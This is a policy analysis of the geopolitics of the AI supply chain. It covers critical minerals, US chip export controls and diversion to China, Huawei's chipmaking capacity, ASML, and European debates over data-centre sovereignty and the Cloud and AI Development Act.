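The Congolese government has tried to raise prices as well. It stopped cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and cobalt prices more than doubled. In December 2025 it offered American investors preferential access to some mining projects, hoping for investment and for help in its war with the M23 rebels. Competition between Washington and Beijing improves its bargaining position, but the government cannot sell minerals from areas that M23 holds. These include Rubaya, which supplies about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors that steady an accelerator's power supply. Landslides there in January and March 2026 helped push the price of tantalum ore from $80 to $257.50 a pound.

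People who live near the mines suffer much of the harm from mining. In Myanmar, which mined an estimated 22,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, miners pump chemicals into hillsides to dissolve the metals, and the runoff pollutes rivers. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among researchers who had studied mining in Africa and Latin America. One concern was that Chinese investors in Argentine lithium had sidestepped environmental licences and consultation with local communities. In the DR Congo, companies had misused research permits to avoid other rules. The participants thought enough standards already existed, but hardly anyone enforced them.

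A race to replace Chinese supply could make this worse, since governments in a hurry have a reason to shorten environmental reviews. It could also help, if buyers who need a second supplier agree to pay for cleaner plants. Carayannis and colleagues note that the EU has begun to relax its supply-chain transparency rules to compete with the United States and China.

### Evidence that would settle the question

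Mineral power over AI could face its hardest test so far when the suspensions end in January 2027. If China restored the ban and enforced its October rules, but chip factories still delivered accelerators on schedule for a year, that power would look weak. It would look strong if deliveries fell behind and the American government relaxed its chip controls to restore supplies. A shortage of magnets for cars would not show whether control of minerals gives power over AI.

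To predict the result, an outsider would need to know how many months' supply of gallium, tungsten gas and indium phosphide manufacturers hold, which most keep secret, and how much dysprosium and terbium plants outside China can sell, and at what price. China will have lost much of this power if those plants can survive without subsidies after Chinese prices fall, but if they close, as Molycorp did, the next export ban will be about as effective as the last one.

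## Do chip export controls preserve a lead?

Chips give the United States its greatest power over other countries' AI. Since October 2022, American officials have limited which accelerators Chinese companies can buy and which machines they can use to make their own. The controls have kept Chinese developers short of compute, though many restricted chips appear to have reached China anyway. It is much harder to tell how far the controls have slowed the development of Chinese models.

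### From a chip's speed to a legal limit

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to distinguish AI accelerators from laptop processors. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same TPP, so the measure doesn't favour one number format over another.

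A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit, but Nvidia has designed other chips to fit the rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first controls to 7 October 2022. They applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. A year after the first controls, BIS dropped the connection test, and Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 to China.

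Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. How fast a trained model runs often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was more useful than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required an export licence for the H20 too. Engineers can design chips to fit any fixed limit, and officials can respond only after they have seen the new product.

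### Chips and machines made abroad

TSMC makes most advanced accelerators in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule covers them by extending American export law to foreign-made chips that are the direct product of certain American technology, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC uses American machines and design software, so it needs an American licence to make a chip above the limits for a Chinese customer. If it ignored the rule, it could lose the machines, the software and its largest customers.

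The equipment controls depend more on allies, because ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines that no American company can fully replace. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the foreign direct product approach to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments had their own controls. It also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

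The Chinese foundry SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from ASML. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To print finer features than one exposure allows, its engineers split the pattern over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so costs rise and more chips fail.

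The share of chips that work, called the yield, matters as much as the number of factories. If a silicon wafer has room for 80 large accelerator chips, a yield of 40 per cent gives SMIC 32 chips to sell, and a yield of 80 per cent would give it 64. SMIC could therefore double its output without new machines by raising its yield, and export controls cannot stop its engineers from learning how to do so.

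### From refusal to case-by-case sales

Until January 2025 the controls mostly became stricter. In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration revised the chip controls and added one on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The framework would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, up to 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the announcement left companies unsure which parts of the older rules still applied.

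The administration then loosened its policy on China within months, reversing its position on the H20 in July 2025 and allowing sales of the more powerful H200 that December. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, BIS reviews applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies.

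A seller may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s for American use, it could send up to 500,000 to China, ten times the quota Biden's officials had planned for most friendly countries. The cap applies to each product separately, so it stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips.

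The seller also has to show that the sale will not delay an American order or take up foundry capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment, so chips from Taiwan have to go there before going to China. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. These conditions protect American customers from shortages, but they do less to limit China's total compute.

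On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) resolved one of the previous year's uncertainties by confirming that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. The requirement dated from November 2023, but companies had asked whether BIS still enforced it. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

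### Rented chips

A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could still rent one abroad, for example in a Malaysian data centre, so that only data crossed the border. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to export law, and confirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by Wiley, an American law firm.

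*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) changed the rules on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a Chinese-owned company. A data-centre owner also needs a licence if it starts serving such a customer later. BIS will decide applications case by case. It still doesn't treat renting as an export.

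The threshold for significant compute is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, in one data centre or across several that work as one. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so a Chinese company can rent roughly 760 of them from an operator before the rule applies. The table gives the equivalent for other chips, calculated from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Accelerator | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Sale to China under the January rule | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
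|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case | 760 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal | 330 |

DeepSeek's V3 model illustrates what this allows. The company reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, using 2.8 million hours of chip time. The same work would take about five months on 760 H100s. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct training at the scale of the largest American developers, whose clusters passed 100,000 accelerators in 2024, but Chinese companies can still run many experiments and train smaller models.

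Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so operators may dispute them. Because the rule covers only chips that leave the country, Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

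A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. Singapore had signed the Pax Silica Declaration less than a year earlier, yet its companies face a restriction that American companies there do not, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of access for trusted partners.

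BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Foundries have to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled accelerator unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now given them fewer ways to show it. The need for such checks was clear by late 2024, after investigators found TSMC-made chips in Huawei's accelerators.

BIS issued the November rule, but, unusually, it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the agency's announcement (BIS, 2026). BIS describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The rule also formally rescinded most of Biden's framework, which BIS had never enforced.

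### How many restricted chips reached China?

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, uses roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 750,000 to 1 million chips. If the estimate is right, diversion has supplied China with far more compute than a few smuggling cases could.

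Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Chinese customs officers record where a product was made, while Taiwanese officials record where it goes next. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

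That difference shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not what is inside them. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. A server with eight advanced accelerators costs that much, but an ordinary one rarely does.

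Judging by their prices, many of these machines probably contain AI chips, but price alone isn't enough to identify the chip model or prove that a particular sale was illegal. Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, since the January rule covers only exports from the United States and Nvidia expects almost no Chinese revenue.

The trade figures also support only part of the total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight accelerators, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 accelerators, which would use 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The other gigawatt or more has to come from earlier years or other routes. SemiAnalysis believes the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips, but it relies partly on private sources and sells the detailed data to subscribers. Outsiders can therefore check that a large flow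 exists more easily than they can check its size.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

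Huang gave no figure that would confirm the 1.5 gigawatts. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He promised to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer at the centre of the inquiry, and to work with the government because "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has created a board committee on export controls and built software to help detect diverted chips.

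The senators wanted more than better compliance. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, said the door to China "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her question also applies to licensed sales, which the administration chose to allow.

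Suppliers have already reacted to the November rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. This suggests the rule will reduce Chinese access to chips, at least for a time, but it also hurts operators in those countries who had broken no law.

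### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Supporters of denial predict that China cannot quickly enough replace the chips it loses. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its output or yield for AI accelerators, so the figures come from officials and news reports. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield for Huawei's most advanced AI chips was close to 40 per cent, twice the level of a year before. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

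If Huawei met that plan, it would still be far behind Nvidia. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so 600,000 of them would provide 7.5 billion TPP in a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. If half of that came from chips like the B200 at $40,000 each, Nvidia sold about 1.3 million chips with a combined 48 billion TPP in three months, roughly 25 times Huawei's planned rate. These assumptions are crude, but no reasonable change to them would close the gap.

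Even so, Huawei is developing new chips faster than it had planned. At its annual conference in September 2026, it announced that the training version of its Ascend 960 would arrive three quarters early (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The company also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, so the earlier launch will help customers only if Huawei can make enough of the chips.

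Memory is one of the main constraints. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer yet made high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own version but has not named the source. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, reported that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to supply their own memory. The American controls also cover this memory, so many customers will find it no easier to obtain than Huawei does.

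Huawei's researchers are working on a way around the shortage. At a conference in February 2027, they plan to describe a memory stack that exchanges 4,096 bits with the processor at a time, twice as many as HBM4, the current industry standard. Its data connections are twice as dense as those in the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More connections can make up for slower memory chips, but manufacturers have to bond five layers precisely, and it is hard to tell from a conference paper how many of the stacks would work.

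Rising prices also suggest scarcity. In September 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50 per cent within two months, as memory became more expensive. The memory shortage is worldwide, so the controls account for only part of the increase.

### Has denial slowed Chinese models?

Chinese developers have less compute than they want. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. A developer short of chips has to divide them between running experiments and serving users, and can do less of both. Liang's statement is good evidence that the controls hinder Chinese developers, since he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

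The models themselves are harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally before BIS changed the rules. Its success therefore showed that the first threshold was badly chosen and that skilled engineers can save compute, but not that a developer without Nvidia chips could train a comparable model.

Diversion makes the comparison even harder. If SemiAnalysis is right, restricted Nvidia chips have probably given China more compute than a year of Huawei's planned 910C production. Supporters of the controls can argue that stricter enforcement would have slowed Chinese developers much more. Opponents can reply that a policy has to work with existing borders, companies and officials, and that 1.5 gigawatts of leakage is a failure. Both arguments depend on that figure, and the public evidence for it is incomplete.

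American developers' access to compute has also grown throughout this period. A Chinese developer that doubles its computing capacity still falls further behind an American one that triples it. The controls can therefore preserve a gap even while Chinese models improve quickly. However, the size of the gap in chips doesn't directly determine how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones.

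### Has denial created competitors?

Opponents predict that export controls will hand the Chinese market to Huawei and deprive American companies of the income they need to stay ahead. Nvidia has lost most of that market. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. In October 2025 Huang said that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

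The financial damage to Nvidia has been small so far. Its total revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion a quarter, so it now takes in $17 billion in about two weeks. In August 2025 Huang estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company, or about a tenth of current revenue. But customers elsewhere buy nearly everything Nvidia can make, so it can sell them the accelerators it cannot sell in China, at least while demand exceeds supply.

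The Chinese government has also limited Nvidia's sales. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips from projects in early construction. These measures weaken the claim that Nvidia lost the Chinese market because of American controls alone, although Chinese officials might have been less eager to replace Nvidia if no foreign government could cut off its supply.

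The January 2026 rule allowed H200 sales that had previously faced near-certain refusal, which partly tested the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Ten months later, Nvidia was still planning for no data-centre revenue from China. Permission to sell had not restored that dependence. American conditions on the sales and Chinese reluctance to buy may both have contributed.

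A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many it can serve. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so another ban on Nvidia would add little to its output. It would, however, let Huawei charge more and spend the money on development, which could matter a great deal once its factories improve. Huawei's chances of becoming the competitor that opponents of export controls predict therefore depend heavily on whether China can replace foreign chipmaking machines.

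Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen, though it had not yet made working chips. China would probably have pursued EUV without the controls, but they have given Chinese foundries a stronger reason to help, because the foundries can no longer expect to buy a better machine from ASML.

### The European stake in ASML

European exporters bear some of the costs of this American strategy. The Dutch government has required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines since September 2023. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which until then had needed an American licence. ASML can still sell less advanced machines to China without a licence. It also services the machines already there, though some of that work now needs Dutch approval.

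China remains one of ASML's most important markets. It accounted for 41 per cent of the company's machine sales in 2024, when Chinese foundries were building up capacity, and about a third in 2025. In January 2026 ASML expected China's share to fall to around a fifth that year. ASML's total sales grew in 2025 despite the controls, largely because chipmakers elsewhere were expanding to meet demand from AI. If that boom ends, ASML will find it harder to make up for lost Chinese sales.

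American politicians want ASML to sell less to China, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to adopt the same equipment controls as the United States. Supporters have a strong technical argument, since SMIC makes advanced chips with DUV machines that ASML sold it. But a ban on such sales would affect Chinese factories that make simple chips for cars and appliances, and it would give Chinese toolmakers their largest home market yet.

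The Dutch government faces other risks besides lost sales. China could respond to export controls by limiting the rare earths that ASML needs for its magnets, while the United States could restrict the American parts in ASML's machines. European officials therefore have an interest in controls narrow enough to defend as their own security policy.

### China's answer and the next tests

China condemned the November rule within a day. Its Foreign Ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said they departed from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither ministry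 named a specific countermeasure. China's suspended rare-earth rules weaken its complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, because they claimed the same power over foreign goods.

China will have an opportunity to retaliate when the suspensions of its mineral controls run out in January 2027. That is before the deadline for data centres that serve Chinese customers. Chinese negotiators could offer another extension in return for generous licences, or let the controls resume if BIS refuses.

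If BIS enforces the rule after 17 February, Chinese developers will lose much of the foreign compute they rent. Supporters of denying China compute should then expect the gap between the best Chinese and American models to widen over the next year or two. They would be wrong if the gap stayed the same or narrowed while diversion fell. If even one Chinese developer matched the best American model using only Chinese-made chips, that would be stronger evidence against them. A Chinese success with smuggled Nvidia chips would be evidence only that the controls were poorly enforced.

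If opponents of the controls are right, Huawei will use its protected market to improve its products and then export them. Large sales of Huawei accelerators to buyers in Malaysia or Brazil who once preferred Nvidia would confirm this. The opponents would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, Huawei still could not meet demand at home, Chinese firms still made little high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia had lost few customers outside China.

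Judging either prediction requires information that companies now keep private. Chinese developers rarely disclose all the chips they used for a model, and some have a legal reason not to. Huawei's shipments would be easier to check if independent laboratories regularly opened its accelerators and identified who made the processor and the memory. BIS could publish the number of licensed chips that reach China and the amount of compute it allows Chinese companies to rent. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether a strong Chinese model came from domestic chips, legal imports, rented machines or smuggled ones, and each explanation would support a different policy.

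## Does it matter who owns the data centres?

Accelerators must be housed, powered and connected before they are useful, so governments that worry about chips also worry about data centres. A government may want data centres on its own soil, owners who answer to its law, or hardware it could replace if a supplier stopped selling. Ownership matters most when a foreign government might order a provider to hand over data or stop serving a customer. Ownership has much less effect on where the money goes, because most of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment from American and Asian companies.

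### Soil, owners and hardware

German inspectors can enter a data centre that Amazon owns in Frankfurt, and local users get quick responses from it, but Amazon also has to obey American courts. If a German company bought the data centre, those courts would lose most of their power over the operator, which would still depend on Nvidia for its next accelerators. American law can also apply to a data centre abroad because it uses American chips, as BIS's November rule on remote access showed for data centres in Southeast Asia.

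The American government's priority is where data centres are built. American companies already own most of the world's largest data centres and design the chips inside them, so officials concentrate on getting more built in the United States. For example, they exempted chips for American data centres from the January 2026 tariff. Chinese companies already run China's data centres under Chinese law, so the Chinese government concentrates on making sure the hardware can be replaced.

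European officials put ownership first. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three companies from outside the EU control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

Sellers can blur these aims. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) warns that companies now sell "sovereign" data centres and models to governments, which lets the companies define the word. The paper compares this with twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to oil-rich land in the Middle East. The comparison is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because AI companies bring the resource with them. That may leave a host government weaker, since it could nationalise an oil well and keep pumping, but accelerators it seized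 would be out of date within a few years.

### Gigawatts and money

The IEA estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and expected them to use 945 by 2030. Dividing each region's figure by the hours in a year gives the average power its data centres draw. Installed capacity is higher, because operators don't run every machine at full power all the time.

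| Region | Share of world data-centre electricity, 2024 | Average draw, 2024 | Expected increase by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 per cent | 21 GW | 27 GW |
| China | 25 per cent | 12 GW | 20 GW |
| Europe, including non-EU countries | 15 per cent | 7 GW | 5 GW |

Private companies pay for most of the growth in American data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of data centres over four years. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for that year, mostly on data centres, though not all in the United States.

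The federal government helps developers mainly by granting permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and to offer federal land for them. But local governments decide on zoning, and utilities and state regulators handle most of the arrangements for supplying power, so a developer who gets a federal permit quickly may still have to wait for zoning approval or power.

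China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with about 53 in the United States and 65 of solar power alone in the EU. About 315 gigawatts of the Chinese total was solar. Even if those panels produce only an eighth of their rated power on average, they supply about 39 gigawatts, nearly twice the extra demand the IEA expects from Chinese data centres by 2030. Factories and electric cars will also use much of that power, but a general shortage of electricity is unlikely to hold back Chinese AI.

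Choosing where in China to build data centres is difficult because most users live in the east, while land and power are cheaper in the west. Under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which began in 2022, planners chose eight regions as national computing hubs. Western hubs such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia take work where delays matter less, like storing backups or training models, and eastern hubs handle requests that need an instant answer. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the western data centres used only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, and that officials were planning a network to sell the rest.

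Chinese spending is much lower than American spending. Bank of America estimated China's AI investment in 2025 at 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion), more than half of it from the government. Officials use this money to favour domestic hardware. They told state-funded data centres that were less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign AI chips, and decided case by case on projects further along.

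Provinces also subsidise power. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres with domestic chips. Those chips need 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. A company that uses 40 per cent more power at half the price pays 30 per cent less for electricity than it would have paid with Nvidia chips, though it still has to adapt its software.

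Europe's public programme is the smallest. The EU and its member states have chosen 19 AI factories, supercomputing centres where start-ups and researchers can get computing time and advice. The Commission also plans up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 accelerators each, supported by a €20 billion fund. At up to 2 kilowatts per accelerator, all five would need at most 1 gigawatt, a tenth of what Stargate's backers announced. The gigafactories would put compute in Europe, partly under public control, but for now they would have to use foreign chips.

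### An American warrant in Frankfurt

Suppose an American prosecutor wants files that a German company keeps with an American cloud provider in Frankfurt. An American court has authority over the provider because its headquarters are in the United States. If the prosecutor shows probable cause, a judge can issue a warrant for the contents of the files. The CLOUD Act of 2018 then obliges the provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Congress passed the law after Microsoft had persuaded an appeals court that a warrant did not reach emails stored in Ireland. Putting the data centre in the name of a German subsidiary gives the files little protection if the American parent can still retrieve them.

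The provider also has to obey the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the files contain personal data. Under Article 48, a foreign court order is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States under the CLOUD Act, but the EU does not. The provider may find another legal ground for the transfer. Otherwise it can ask the American judge to consider the conflict, and if the judge refuses, it has to break one law or the other.

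The CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt files when only the customer has the key. Such encryption protects stored records better than data in use, because a model generally can't answer questions about a document that is still encrypted. American courts can have authority over a European cloud company that does enough business in the United States, so European ownership reduces the risk without removing it.

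There is little public evidence that American authorities have used this power against European organisations. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, but said it had not happened. Amazon reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has given the American government no business or government content stored outside the United States. These are the companies' own accounts, and American law can require them to keep some orders secret, particularly in intelligence cases.

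### Who has lost access?

The CLOUD Act lets prosecutors obtain data, but it does not let them switch off a service. American sanctions can cut people off, because they forbid American companies to provide services to anyone listed. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account.

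Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Both versions could be true, since one person can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract, but it is unclear who decided to disconnect the official. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who came under sanctions in August 2025, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

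American sanctions have cut off individual Europeans, but no European government or large company is publicly known to have lost its whole cloud service this way. A case in India shows how it could happen. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, not the United States, imposed sanctions on the company. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

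The widest cut-off of European users resulted from the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026. European ownership of data centres would not have prevented it, because Anthropic controlled the models' weights.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

With its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Capacity would have to grow by 17 to 25 per cent a year. Governments would designate "acceleration zones" where authorities have at most 12 months to grant a permit. The Commission could also name strategic projects, which could then get public support more easily.

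The proposal's most contested part covers cloud services for public bodies. It sets four levels of assurance, each including the requirements of the levels below it. The table is based on Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at the American firm Covington.

| Level | Main requirements | Can a foreign-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
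| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes, if no foreign authority can make it report software flaws that nobody has yet exploited |
| 2 | All operating staff and equipment in the EU; a cybersecurity certificate | Yes, with safeguards against foreign data access, sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only from countries the Commission approves |
| 4 | EU control of all the software and its development | No |

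Providers would assess themselves for level 1. For the higher levels, they would pay for an independent audit, repeat it every year and apply to a national authority. The authority's decision would be valid throughout the EU unless another country objected.

Level 2 may be harder for American companies to meet than it looks, because no contract can release them from their duty to obey American sanctions. One solution is for a European company to run the American software, as the French defence company Thales already does with Google's cloud through its subsidiary S3NS. Such a service might pass the ownership test at level 3, but Google's continued work on the software would rule out level 4. Level 4, as Covington's lawyers describe it, covers ownership and software, so even meeting it would not give Europe a replacement for Nvidia's chips.

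Within a year of the law taking effect, each government would have to decide which public activities help to preserve public order and which level each one needs. If the French government put hospital records at level 3, a public hospital in Lyon that used an American cloud would have at most 12 months to move. Activities that don't help to preserve public order would need only level 1. A public body could ask for an exception if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had failed, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

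Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would also have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to European technology, such as using chips designed or made in the EU. This credit must not decide who wins the contract, and the recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120. An American bidder that received no credit could still win by scoring more than 15 points higher on price and quality. Governments would aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

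The proposal was still under negotiation in November 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow. Parliament had a draft report by late November but still had to agree on a final text with the Council.

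Connect Europe, which represents large telecoms operators, welcomed the draft but urged caution about extending mandatory sovereignty rules to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. Under the Commission's proposal, private companies in sectors such as energy and banking may assess their cloud risks voluntarily, but the Commission could later require some of them to do so. In its position paper, Connect Europe (2026) also warned that acceleration zones could favour the few large companies that can mobilise resources quickly. If so, the zones, which are meant to increase capacity in Europe, could strengthen the American data centre owners whose market share the Commission wants to reduce.

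### Is it discrimination?

American companies object that the rules judge a provider by its nationality. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argues that the Commission would exclude trusted companies because of where they are headquartered and leave users with fewer products. In October the association publicised a study that put the cost of the sovereignty rules at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate (Peters, *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, 2026).

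Any such total is uncertain, because governments have not yet decided which services need level 3 or 4. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the Commission's impact assessments, was also concerned about cost. It asked the Commission to include the cost of moving to new providers in its summary table because this would affect the total.

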